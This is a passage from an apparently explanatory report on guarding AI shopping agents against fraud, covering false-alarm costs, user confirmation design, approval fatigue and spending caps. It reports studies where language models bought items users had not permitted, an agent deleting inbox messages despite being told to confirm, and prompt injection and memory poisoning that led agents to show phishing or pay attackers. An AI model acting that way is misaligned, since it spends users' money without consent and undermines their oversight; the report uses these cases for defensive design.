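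Paying staff to review flags makes small payments especially hard to protect. Srivastava and Paul assume that a human review costs $1, while the median payment in their data was $0.007. Reviewing a fraudulent payment of that size would cost 143 times the amount saved. In their test, running the detectors cost $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect $18 of payments. At ten cents a review, the total cost was still 1.3 times the value of the payments. When they varied the payment size, the total cost about equalled the value of the payments at a median of $0.05. For payments above about $0.50, the cost came mostly from missed fraud.

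They suggest reviewing an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, instead of reviewing each payment. This makes sense under the cost rule, because L then covers everything the agent might spend before someone stops it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addressed a similar problem earlier, for computer break-ins. It points out that acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times.

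### Fewer false alarms can cost more

*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) shows why anyone evaluating a check should count costs as well as mistakes. The study compared the Spanish bank BBVA's existing fraud detector with a classifier that used 236 features, many of them summaries of the card's past use. It tested both on 1.852 million transactions, with each set to catch about 89% of fraud.

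| | Existing system | New model | New model, weighted by amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 289,124 | 53,592 | 133,254 |
| Missed frauds | 4,741 | 5,247 | 4,729 |
| Cost of false alarms | €319,422 | €39,342 | €183,503 |
| Cost of missed fraud | €125,138 | €638,941 | €71,564 |
| Total cost | €444,560 | €678,283 | €255,066 |

The first version of the new model raised precision from about 12% to 41%, but it would have cost the bank more than the system it was meant to replace. It missed only about 500 more frauds, but they were much larger. The team then multiplied each transaction's estimated fraud risk by its amount and set a new threshold. This version raised more than twice as many false alarms as the first, but it was the cheapest of the three. The cost rule likewise compares pL, rather than p alone, with the other costs.

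The ACAGS results show a similar difference between counts and amounts. The system stopped 65% of fraudulent transactions, but those transactions accounted for 83% of the money at risk. The detection rate can therefore understate the value of a detector that catches mostly large frauds.

The precision figures from BBVA are too high for ordinary use, because Wedge and colleagues tested only cards with at least one fraud. About 2.3% of the transactions on those cards were fraudulent, compared with about 0.014% in the bank's full records. The first version wrongly flagged 2.96% of legitimate transactions. If that rate held for all the bank's cards, precision would fall from 41% to about 0.4%. The true figure could be higher, because cards with no history of fraud may produce fewer false alarms.

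More recent evidence also shows that most flags are wrong, even with much better models. When Ant International's model ranked payments in stored data by risk, about nine in ten of those it ranked riskiest were legitimate.

### Who pays for a mistake

In the BBVA calculation, a false alarm cost about €1.10 on average. Wedge and colleagues assumed that half of refused sales would go through on a second try, and that the bank would lose a 1.75% fee on the rest. They left out the shop's lost sale and the customer's inconvenience, and listed the effect on customer loyalty as something to measure later.

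For Ana's €340 suitcase, this method would put the cost of a wrong refusal at about €3. If D were €3 instead of €20, the check would start refusing purchases at a probability of 3.5% instead of 22%. A bank that counted only its own fee would therefore refuse many purchases that its customers would prefer to be asked about.

Missed fraud also costs some parties more than others. Customers bore 38% of card-fraud losses in the EEA in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB, but their share ranged from 12% to more than 87% across countries. For US debit cards in 2023, the Federal Reserve reports that merchants bore 49.9% of the losses, card issuers 28.3% and cardholders 21.8%. The cardholders' share was below 1.8% in 2011.

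Each party has a reason to use its own share of the loss in place of L. If Ana expected to bear 38% of a €340 fraud, she would want to be asked only when the probability of fraud was above about 0.5%, compared with 0.18% for the full loss. Someone who bears none of the loss would have no financial reason to ask her. The rule protects everyone only if L and D include the costs to all of them.

### Estimating wrong refusals

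Fraud is usually discovered when a cardholder complains, but a wrongly refused payment often leaves no evidence that it was legitimate. Riskified's *How Consumers Respond To False Declines* acknowledges that it is hard to know which declined transactions should have been approved. Most published estimates therefore come from surveys, many of them sponsored by companies that sell fraud prevention.

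The most repeated figure for false alarms comes from *Overcoming False Positives* (Marchini and Van Dyke, 2015), a study by the research firm Javelin. It estimated that 15% of US cardholders had at least one payment declined for suspected fraud in a year, and that the declined payments totalled $118 billion. Riskified, which sells fraud screening to online shops, commissioned the study's survey of 3,200 consumers.

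The $118 billion is the value of the payments that banks and shops declined, not the money they lost, so it isn't directly comparable to the $9 billion that Javelin gave for actual card fraud, though people often compare the two. Some of the declined customers paid another way, and a shop that loses a sale keeps the goods. If half the purchases went through on a second try and shops earned a 10% margin, their lost profit would be about $6 billion, less than the fraud. These assumptions are illustrative too, and the estimate leaves out customers who never return.

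That last cost may be substantial. In the same study, as quoted by Wedge and colleagues, 26% of shoppers said they spent less at a merchant after a decline, and 32% said they stopped shopping there. What they actually did may differ, and some would have blamed the shop for their bank's decision.

Estimates can also differ a lot between studies. In another Javelin report, *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines*, Marchini (2018) put the share of consumers affected in 2017 at 6.7%, less than half the earlier figure. Fraud detection may have improved, or the two surveys may have asked about different things.

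Merchants and fraud-prevention vendors disagree widely about how many rejected orders are good. Riskified, one of these vendors, cites a 2015 survey in which 65% of merchants believed that fewer than 5% of the orders they rejected were good. In Riskified's own data, an average of 66% of rejected orders were good. Riskified profits if merchants think they reject too many good orders, but most merchants never find out what a rejected customer would have done, so they have little basis for their own estimates.

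Newer figures have similar problems. PYMNTS's *Payment Declines Hit Gen Z Harder Than Any Other Generation* cites an estimate of $50 billion in lost revenue and reports that 47% of merchants think up to 5% of legitimate orders are wrongly flagged. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 5% in Riskified's survey, which is a share of rejected orders. If a shop receives 1,000 good orders and rejects 50 of them along with 10 fraudulent ones, it has rejected 5% of its good orders, but 83% of its rejections are wrong.

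Some estimates also combine wrong refusals with other problems. PYMNTS's *43% of Retailers Say False Declines Are a Major Problem for Shoppers* describes a survey of 300 executives at large online retailers, produced with the payment company Nuvei. PYMNTS reports from the same study that 11% of US firms' online payments fail. Payments can also fail because a card has expired or the account is empty, so the 11% figure is a poor measure of wrong refusals.

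Claims about individual products are often too vague to compare. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025) repeats Mastercard's claim of 30% fewer false declines and PayPal's claim of a false-positive rate below 5%. Mastercard's figure can't be converted into a number of false declines without a starting rate. If PayPal's figure means that it flags nearly 5% of legitimate payments, then at the European fraud rate for remote card payments, only about 1.3% of flagged payments would be fraudulent, even if the system caught all fraud.

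A company can better estimate how many false alarms it raises by scoring payments without acting on the scores, as Ant did for eight weeks, and waiting to see which payments prove fraudulent. It could also let through a small random sample of the payments it would normally refuse, though it would lose some money to fraud. If a consistency check asks the user about a flagged payment, the company learns from the answer whether the flag was a false alarm, unless the user answers wrongly.

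### Who gets the false alarms

An average false-alarm rate can hide large differences between users. There are reasons to expect more false alarms for people with irregular incomes, frequent travellers and people with short histories, but direct measurements are hard to find. The PYMNTS survey found that the share of consumers with a declined payment in the past month rose by 15% between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 50% among Generation Z. Those figures include every kind of decline, so the larger rise among young people may be because they had less money in their accounts.

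Irregular income causes false alarms if a check expects everyone's spending to vary by the same amount. Suppose the check uses Ana's spread of 0.7 on the log scale for all users and sets its limit to flag the largest 0.5% of her expected purchases. Ana makes 200 purchases a year, so she would get about one false alarm. A freelancer with the same median and number of purchases but a spread of 1.0, perhaps because she delays large purchases until clients pay her, would exceed the limit on 3.6% of them and get about seven false alarms a year.

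The check could use each person's own spread, which would give both women about one false alarm a year but leave the freelancer with weaker protection. A €340 purchase would be flagged for Ana, because it is 2.8 spreads above her median, but would pass for the freelancer, because it is 2.0 spreads above hers. Equal false-alarm rates can therefore let thieves take more from some users before the check flags a purchase. Spending limits that users set themselves would reduce this difference, because they don't depend on past variation.

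Fraud rates for European card payments were about 17 times higher when the other party's payment company was outside the EEA than for domestic payments, according to the EBA and ECB. A check that accounts for this difference will rate an honest traveller's purchases as riskier. If the base rate of fraud were one in 10,000 at home and 17 in 10,000 abroad, a purchase flagged by ACAGS would have a 0.6% probability of being fraudulent at home and 9.7% abroad. With Ana's illustrative costs, the check should ask the user in both cases. A check that could only approve or refuse would approve the domestic purchase and refuse the foreign one, even though about nine in ten such foreign purchases would be ones the traveller wanted.

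The same reasoning affects anyone in a group with more fraud. Prepaid cards have the highest fraud rate in the Federal Reserve's figures, and people without bank accounts may depend on them. Hayashi (2026), in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, cites research showing that financially vulnerable consumers are more likely to experience fraud and bear losses from it. Some extra checking could benefit them, but honest members of the group would also face more questions and refusals because of crimes against others.

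New users have few past purchases to compare with such group averages. Almost every seller is new to them at first, so a check that treats new sellers as suspicious will flag their purchases most often in their first weeks. Borrowing data from similar users, as in section 2, only partly solves this.

A wrong refusal can also do more harm to some people than to others. If Ana has a second card, she can probably still buy her suitcase. Someone with one card who needs a train ticket that night may have no other way to pay. If that raises D from €20 to €100 and the other costs stay the same, the probability of a bad purchase at which the check should refuse instead of asking rises from 22% to about 59%. Designers can look for such problems by comparing false-alarm rates separately by length of history, variation in spending and share of foreign purchases, and by counting refusals separately from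 questions.

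## Learning when the user wants to be asked

Wanting a product is different from wanting an agent to buy it without asking. Ana might love a coat but still want to see it before she pays, especially if the shop doesn't accept returns. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks to an agent, but only about one in ten would let it complete a purchase alone.

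The decision rule in section 5 assigned the same €0.50 cost to a question for every user. A question that annoys one user may reassure another, so a check could try to learn which purchases each user wants to be asked about.

### What people allow an agent to buy

Shimizu and colleagues at the research arm of the fashion retailer ZOZO built shopping scenarios from real reviews of clothes and hotels. In the clothing scenarios, each shopper had mentioned the same concern, such as poor fit, in reviews of at least two purchases. The starting version of each scenario was favourable in every way: the product suited the shopper's taste, the product information settled the concern, the shopper could return the item, the price was 60% of a stated limit, and there was no hurry.

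The team then changed one factor at a time while keeping the product and the request the same. They tested 16 language models under five instructions, ranging from "if there is any doubt, ask me" to "just buy the best match". The table gives the results for clothes.

| Factor | Change | How the models responded |
|---|---|---|
| Product evidence | Reviews disagree about the shopper's concern, or nothing addresses it | Declined to buy 100% of the time under the most cautious instruction, 60% under the most permissive |
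| Reversibility | Final sale, no returns | Declined 92% of the time under the most cautious instruction, 17% under the most permissive |
| Price | From 12% to 90% of the limit, and in a later test 120% | Ignored the price below the limit unless the instruction was cautious, and almost never bought above it |
| Urgency | Low stock, combined with no product evidence | Declined 100% of the time under the most cautious instruction, 58% under the most permissive |

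Fifteen people judged 270 of these scenarios. Each played the part of the shopper and chose the most the agent could do: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. One member of the research team judged all 270 and the other fourteen people judged 60 each, which gave 1,110 labels.

Even when every factor was favourable, people chose not to let the agent buy automatically in 37 of 63 labels, and in 33 of those 37 they wanted it to confirm first. A good match is therefore not enough for many people. Two people judging the same scenario agreed 71% of the time when the item was final sale, 39% when the price had changed, and 34% when the product was a poor match for the shopper's taste. A single rule for all users would therefore work better for final sales than for price changes.

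### Where models went further

When the prompt said the user had delegated the purchase, the models often bought without permission. In cases where a person had not allowed an automatic purchase, the rate at which models made one ranged from 39% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 87% (Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B), with GPT-5.5 at 51%. The prompt encouraged this by saying that the user didn't want messages unless truly necessary and that merely recommending a product would leave the task unfinished. The study included no Claude models.

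In 60% of the purchases that models made on weak evidence, the model had recorded that the evidence was missing or conflicting, so it had not misread it. When the evidence was weak, low stock made people more cautious, but it made models under the most permissive instruction 12 percentage points more likely to buy.

A second model fixed part of the problem by reading only the shopper's concern and the product information, and replacing the purchase with a question to the shopper if the information didn't settle the concern. This stopped every purchase based on weak evidence and produced 181 questions, compared with 657 if the agent had confirmed every purchase. However, the researchers had created the gaps in the evidence deliberately, and real product pages are messier, so the model would probably miss some gaps in practice.

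### Predicting one person's line

Shimizu and colleagues also tried to learn where each person drew the line between automatic purchases and the rest. They used logistic regression, which turns the conditions of a purchase into a probability:

$$P(\text{automatic}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k x_k$$

Each xₖ records a condition, such as whether the sale is final, and each βₖ measures how much that condition matters to this person. Suppose Ana's answers give s = 1 for a returnable item, which corresponds to a 73% probability that she would allow an automatic purchase. If a final sale lowers s by 2, the probability drops to 27% and the check should prompt her for approval.

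When given 30 to 40 of a person's own labels, the model had a median score of 0.79 across people, with individual scores from 0.61 to 0.93. The score appears to be accuracy, the share of new cases in which the model correctly predicted whether the person would allow an automatic purchase. Most people withheld permission most of the time, so a baseline that always guessed each person's more common answer would have been right about 68% of the time.

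Accuracy also treats both kinds of error as equal, although an unwanted purchase is usually worse than an unnecessary question. One version of the predictor used other people's answers to compensate for the small number of labels, much like the formula for short histories in section 2. It correctly identified 77% of the purchases the person would have allowed, but about 35% of the purchases it would have made automatically were ones the person had not allowed. That error rate is too high for the prediction to replace permission, but the prediction could still help a check decide which permitted purchases to ask the user about.

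There is good evidence that users differ in when they want to be asked. A model trained on someone's own labels predicted their other answers with a median score of about 0.72, while the same model trained on other people's labels scored between 0.30 and 0.68. Changing the agent's model or instruction was a poor substitute for training on the user's own labels, because it mainly made the agent buy more or less often overall.

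Giving the agent the person's rules worked better. The researchers turned each person's labels into a short list of rules, such as "confirm first when nonreturnable", and added it to the prompt. The rate of unauthorised automatic purchases fell for all 16 models, to between 11% and 48%. But the models also failed to make 36% of the automatic purchases that people had allowed, up from 15%.

What the predictor learned about clothes did not help it with hotels, or vice versa. When choosing between the three possible answers, it scored 0.83 to 0.91 within one domain but only 0.31 to 0.32 across domains, about the same as random guessing. Shimizu and colleagues conclude that the same factors matter in both domains but a person's sensitivity to those factors differs between them. People allowed automatic purchases in 50% of hotel labels and 25% of clothing labels. One reason may be that cancelling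 a refundable room was free in these scenarios, while returning clothes cost about $8. The cross-domain result comes from the one person who judged all 270 scenarios, so other people's preferences might carry over better.

If they don't, Ana would need to teach the check separately about clothes, travel and groceries. If the check learned only from real purchases, it would take her at least 15 years to answer 30 questions at the rate of two false alarms a year from section 5. A designer would probably have to show her hypothetical purchases when she sets up the agent.

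The study leaves it unclear how reliable such answers would be. The participants played shoppers described on a card, so none spent their own money or received unwanted goods. Most came from the researchers' professional and academic network. Nobody judged the same scenario twice, so some of the differences between people may reflect passing moods or ambiguous scenarios. The predictor's success suggests the answers were not pure noise, but a real test would follow people as an agent spends their money.

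### Lessons from data permissions

Phone designers faced a similar problem when apps began requesting location, contacts and other private data. Many phones ask the user the first time an app requests a type of data, then apply that answer from then on. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues tested this rule on 131 Android users in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017). About once a day, over an average of 32 days, each user's phone asked whether they would have allowed a request that an app had just made.

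People would have blocked 60% of the requests. The first-answer rule matched their decisions 84% of the time. A classifier that also considered the circumstances, such as whether the app was on screen, matched 96.8% of the time, and it could pass uncertain cases to the user. A shopping check that permanently approved a seller after one purchase would have the same flaw as the first-answer rule, because a user who accepts a new shop for a €15 cable may not trust it with a €340 purchase.

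Newer systems try to predict which data an AI agent may share. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and collected their decisions about health, finance and other data. Their predictor combines a language model, which generalises from the user's own past decisions, with a second method that uses the answers of people who decided similarly. It was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time on the cases it was confident about. With no history for the user, it was right 66.9% of the time, and adding decisions from one to four earlier tasks improved that by 10.8%.

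Flemings, Yi and colleagues, in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, take a stricter approach with a system called ARIEL. It asks whether an earlier decision logically implies the new one:

1. A language model places the details of each request in a hierarchy, for example ranking a full Social Security number as more sensitive than a partial one.
2. Fixed rules compare the new request with the user's earlier decisions.
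3. If an earlier decision settles the matter, ARIEL applies it. Otherwise it asks the user.

If a user let a bank have her full number to open an account, ARIEL infers that the same bank may have part of the number for the same purpose. On requests the user would approve, ARIEL's F1 error was up to 40.6% lower than that of a language model that simply read the earlier decisions. The F1 error is the gap between F1, the combined score introduced in section 4, and a perfect 1, so a 40.6% reduction would raise a score of 0.80 to about 0.88. Unlike a bare probability such as 73%, ARIEL's output also includes a reason that the user can inspect.

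Three ideas transfer well to purchases: learning from similar users, deciding only when the predictor is confident, and keeping the predictor in ordinary software that the agent's language model can't reach, as Wu and colleagues propose. The accuracy figures transfer less well. A predictor that was right about 94.4% of Ana's 200 purchases a year would still be wrong about 11 of them.

ARIEL's logic also needs changing, because purchases don't form a simple hierarchy. A user who approved a suitcase at €340 may not approve the same suitcase at €70, because a price that low could be a sign of a fake. Buying the suitcase twice also costs twice as much, whereas telling a bank the same number twice reveals nothing new. An earlier approval would therefore need a price range, a quantity and an expiry date before it could apply to a later purchase.

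A more basic limit is that these systems predict how the user would answer an honest request. Flemings and colleagues assume that nobody designs requests to manipulate the agent. A hijacked shopping agent could propose something Ana would normally approve, and an accurate predictor would let it through.

### When users contradict themselves

A check that learns from users needs a way to determine which of their statements are reliable. For *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, a study of phone permissions, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) collected 14,682 decisions from 307 people. Each person had also written a short statement about how they felt about sharing data. The researchers compared each person's decisions with those that two language models made with and without the statement.

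The statements raised average agreement with users only slightly, from 66.5% to 70.4% for GPT-4o and from 67.4% to 69.9% for Mistral Medium 3. For individual users, the change in agreement with either model ranged from a gain of 55 percentage points to a loss of 33.

Security improved overall, because both models became less likely to allow something the user had denied. The exception was a set of requests that brought no apparent benefit or had nothing to do with the app's purpose. On these, the statements raised Mistral's rate of allowing what the user had denied, from 4.4% to 8.8%. Users themselves allowed 45% of such requests, so a model that follows its user more closely can copy the user's carelessness.

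Some users also came to see their first decisions as careless. When GPT-4o disagreed with a user about whether to allow a request, the researchers showed the user its decision and reasons. Users then accepted the model's choice 49% of the time. The rate was 60% when the user had allowed the request and the model denied it, and 27% when the user had denied it and the model allowed it. Users may have noticed something they had missed, or a confident explanation may have persuaded them.

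*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a similar conflict in a test that included purchases. 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as adding $12 of travel insurance or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action, a second group decided only on the actions that a model passed to them, and a third group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

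The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked, they approved 133 of 199 actions that went beyond the task, including the lounge pass 19 times out of 31. Overall, they blocked 40% of such actions, while the people who approved everything one at a time blocked 60%. They also approved 24 of 56 extra actions that they had said beforehand the agent should never take. Yet they felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

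Yan's study involved no real money and can't show why the group with rules approved more. Still, it suggests that choosing "ask" only postpones a decision, possibly to a moment when the user is in a hurry. Yan proposes looking for a pattern in the user's answers and then offering a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as automatic approval for one recipient.

A reasonable policy is to let an approval apply only to the purchase in question. If Ana said she never wants final-sale items and then approves one, the check should let the agent buy that item and keep her rule. It can ask later whether she wants to change the rule. This respects her latest decision without letting a hurried tap remove a rule she had time to think about.

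### What a confirmation needs

A confirmation protects the user only if the agent can't skip it. Yan cites a case where a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", and it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway. A model can fail to follow an instruction, so software outside the agent has to hold the payment until the user answers.

The message must also describe what will happen in terms the user can judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval message showed a technical command without explaining its effect. The equivalent in shopping would be an "Approve checkout?" message that doesn't name the shop or the total. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds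 of questions per session.

The confirmation message for a purchase should include the item, the seller, the full price with delivery, the delivery address and the return terms. It should also include the user's request that the purchase is meant to fulfil and the reason confirmation is needed, so that the user can notice a purchase that nobody requested.

These facts must reach the user by a route that the agent's inputs can't alter. If the agent wrote the message, a hijacked agent could describe gift cards as a suitcase. The check should instead take the price and the goods from the merchant's signed checkout, and the request from its own copy of what the user typed. Ordinary code should then display them on a screen like the trusted surface in AP2, the payment protocol described in section 3. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that human approval is meaningful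 only if the person can see independently what the system is doing.

Some text will still come from the seller. A product title could contain "already approved by your bank", so the screen should label such text as the seller's description and limit its length. A warning that only two are left is also the seller's claim, so the message can leave it out.

Finally, the approval must apply only to the order on the screen. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had approved an action expecting one thing and watched the agent do another. In a purchase, the hash that AP2 uses to detect altered orders can prevent this.

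### How repeated questions lose attention

Even a well-designed message fails if the user stops reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files.

Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. A careful user would approve nearly everything if nearly every request were safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Detecting carelessness requires a test in which some requests are known to be dangerous.

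Anthropic ran such a test, according to the developer site Hyrax. Human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more questions. Overall, they let through 86% of the dangerous commands, compared with the 20% of bad purchases that users confirmed in the cost example in section 5. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most questions with its own classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. A shop name and a price are also easier to judge than a line of code. The decline during a session is more relevant to shopping than the overall rate, because it suggests that people catch fewer problems as they answer more questions.

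People's own accounts are consistent with this. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. The researchers advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A check that did so could mistake Ana's fatigue for a wish not to be asked at all.

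*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that a system that asks more is not automatically safer, because beyond some point the extra questions use up the attention that users will need for a dangerous action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and concludes that commercial agents tend to offer either constant requests or automated review that users can't always control.

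The subject of the question also seems to matter. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but approved almost every individual step. The plans may have been worse than the steps, but people may also read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them and each matters more. A shopping agent should therefore ask one question about a complete purchase, rather than separate questions about opening a shop's website, filling the basket and entering an address.

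### Asking Ana about the suitcase

In Case B, the €340 suitcase at 3 a.m., the check needs to ask Ana only whether she accepts the new seller. With an invented shop name and delivery terms, the message could read:

> Buy this suitcase from Larkhill Luggage, a shop you haven't used before?
>
> One suitcase, €340 including delivery to your home. Your limit is €350.
>
> Seller's description: "medium, soft shell".
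>
> You can return it within 30 days. Return postage costs about €15.
>
> This matches your request from yesterday at 19:20. We won't buy anything until you answer.
>
> Buy it / Find another seller / Cancel the suitcase

The question comes first because Ana may read nothing else. The price limit and return terms follow because they help her judge how much she could lose. The message leaves out the time of the payment because, when an agent is paying, the time does little to help detect fraud. Ana has two ways to refuse because, as Salerno and colleagues point out, rejecting one action is different from rejecting the whole approach. For example, she may dislike the shop but still need a suitcase.

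The agent should send the message silently and let Ana answer in the morning. For reversible purchases, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the purchase goes ahead unless the user cancels it. That could work for a returnable suitcase in the afternoon, but at 3 a.m. the countdown would end while Ana was asleep. If the agent waits, the price might rise overnight, so Ana could decide in advance whether an expiring offer justifies waking her.

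If Ana chooses "Buy it", the approval covers this suitcase at this price from this shop. A separate screen can then let her choose whether to be asked the same question for every new seller or only for household orders. If the seller had been familiar, the rules in section 3 would have let the agent buy without asking. Many people in Shimizu and colleagues' study would still have wanted to confirm the purchase, even if every factor favoured it, so the setup screen should also let Ana choose to see every purchase above an amount she sets.

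## Harms that look normal and records that have been altered

In Case C, the hijacked agent proposes €62 of overpriced household goods from Ana's usual marketplace. The order is under her €80 limit, and the check approves it without showing her a confirmation message. A deviation score catches a harmful purchase only when the harm also makes the purchase unusual. Spending caps can limit what gets past it. The score also relies on records of Ana's behaviour and wishes, which other people can sometimes alter.

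### Why Case C passes

The household goods in Case C cost €62. About 36% of Ana's purchases cost that much or more, so the price has a surprise of 1.03. The familiar seller adds 0.07, for a total of 1.1. The gift cards in Case A score 8.6 on the same two features. If a fair price for the household goods was €40, an order at that price would have scored about 0.6, so the €22 overcharge added only 0.5. A threshold low enough to flag Case C would also flag about 40% of the purchases Ana makes herself.

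A classifier trained on confirmed fraud would also have trouble detecting these harmful orders, because honest orders have the same features. ACAGS, the guard system tested on synthetic card data, approved over a quarter of transactions by compromised agents for much the same reason.

More detailed records could help the check catch large overcharges on things Ana buys regularly. The merchant's signed checkout lists each item and its price, so the check could compare today's price for detergent with what she paid last time. This would work less well for products she has never bought, and promotions and new pack sizes would cause some false alarms.

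### Harm that fits the profile

*Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes several ways to steer an agent while it stays within its authority. Planted text can lead it to pay a higher price, buy a larger quantity or add an unwanted extra. An agent told to buy a particular brand may buy a convincing look-alike from a fake seller. The article offers no measurements, but its examples show how a validly authorised purchase can be one the user never intended.

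A substituted product can have the same price and category as the one Ana requested, and if it is sold on her usual marketplace, her card record may show the same seller. The check could compare the product number and the individual seller with her request. A counterfeit with a copied product number would still pass, and Ana might discover it only after delivery.

Small losses are easy to overlook even when someone reads the statement. An extra €3 on each of 54 household orders a year would cost Ana €162. Repeated small losses also got past Ghosh's transaction guard.

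Deceived users are a different problem because they give the instruction themselves. In the UK, criminals took £576.4 million in 2025 through authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending a bank transfer, according to Financial Planning Today's *Crooks steal £1.3bn through payment fraud*. Purchase scams, where the victim pays for goods that never arrive, made up 71% of the 248,070 cases and cost £118.1 million. They averaged about £670 a case, compared with nearly £15,000 for investment scams. A deviation score has a better chance of catching investment scams than the far more common purchase scams.

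Manipulation of the payer accounted for over half the value of fraudulent credit transfers across the EEA in 2024, according to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025). A genuine login and a genuine instruction are therefore poor evidence that a payment is safe. The figures cover bank transfers generally and don't measure how often scammers deceive people who use shopping agents.

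Asking a deceived user for confirmation achieves little, because she will probably say yes. If Ana would confirm 95% of the payments she was deceived into making, then under the cost rule in section 5 the check should ask about a €340 payment only when the probability of fraud is between about 2.9% and 5.7%. Below that range the question isn't worth her time, and above it the check should refuse. To estimate the probability, the check would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as other customers' reports about the seller.

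### Capping the loss

Limits can restrict the damage even when the check has no idea that a purchase is bad. Let c be the most the agent may spend on one purchase without asking, and M the most it may spend in a month without asking. If k bad purchases with prices x₁ to xₖ go through before Ana's monthly review, then

$$\text{undetected loss} \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i \le \min(kc,\ M)$$

Ana's €80 limit alone doesn't cap her total loss, because k can keep growing. With a monthly cap of €200 as well, she can lose at most €200 a month, for example on two worthless orders at €80 and one at €40. If the agent instead spent the €200 on goods as overpriced as those in Case C, she would lose about €71, because the goods would still be worth something.

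The bound holds only under certain conditions:

- The check counts pending payments, so that several orders submitted together can't each pass before the total updates.
- The cap covers every card and account the agent can use.
- The month is a rolling 30 days. A calendar-month cap would allow €200 on 31 January and another €200 the next day.
- Ana reviews the purchases every 30 days and recognises the bad ones. If she reviews them every 90 days, the bound rises to €600.

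The cap doesn't apply to purchases Ana confirms, so she could still lose more than the cap by approving a bad one. It also doesn't protect against data theft.

A lower cap means more questions for the user. Suppose the agent places 54 household orders a year at €50 each: four a month for eight months, five a month for three months, and seven in December. The check prompts the user to confirm any order that would take the month's unconfirmed spending over the cap. For simplicity, the table uses calendar months and the earlier figure of €0.50 per question.

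| Monthly cap, and the most Ana can lose | Questions a year | Cost of questions | Yearly chance of a worst-case attack that justifies lowering the cap to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| €350 | 0 | €0 | |
| €300 | 1 | €0.50 | 1% |
| €200 | 6 | €3 | 2.5% |
| €150 | 18 | €9 | 12% |

For example, lowering the cap from €200 to €150 protects another €50, but the extra questions cost €6 a year. The lower cap is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of losing the full amount exceeds 12% a year. The cost may be higher than €6, because people read less carefully as questions accumulate.

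A tight monthly cap can also alert Ana to small overcharges. In a normal month, four €50 orders exactly fill a €200 cap. If one costs €62, the total reaches €212 and the check prompts Ana about the last order. The prompt could list the month's purchases, but Ana would still have to notice which price was wrong. Lowering her limit per purchase to €60 would flag Case C directly, but it wouldn't lower the monthly bound, because a hijacked agent could place more, smaller orders.

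### Text written by other people

The caps need only a correct running total. Comparisons with past behaviour and stated preferences need many more records, some of which contain text that other people wrote, such as payment references, product titles and messages.

The security company Blue41 found that text in the description of a tiny incoming transfer caused a European bank's AI assistant to show the customer a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank. The bank's filters didn't stop the attack because the text looked ordinary on its own. Blue41 sells monitoring for such assistants, and it doesn't name the bank or give a success rate.

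False text in an agent's memory can affect many later purchases. *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, d'Oleire Uquillas's Princeton summary of tests on cryptocurrency agents, reports that even the strongest models followed altered memories more than half the time. Marking sensitive text with special tags didn't help. Requiring confirmation helped little, because the agent put the attacker's address in the confirmation request. Extra training cut the attack's success rate to about 2% on simpler tasks. The study dates from 2025, but its result on confirmation requests supports the advice in section 6 not to let the agent write them.

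Planted text can do harm without containing an instruction. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added 360 plain false statements to an agent's memory, about 1.2% of its contents. The agent's accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85% to 30%. A filter that had caught 83% of indirect injections in another test rejected none of the 360. A false statement about which marketplace Ana prefers looks just like a true one, so a filter would already need the correct answer to tell them apart.

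The simplest way to protect the profile is to leave such text out of it. The deviation score needs amounts, times, seller identifiers and categories, which the check can store as numbers and codes. Blue41 likewise advises banks not to give an assistant any field it doesn't need, and to treat the fields it does receive as data rather than instructions. Blue41 reports that the bank's changes fixed the problem but doesn't say what they were, so this is weak evidence for removing text in particular.

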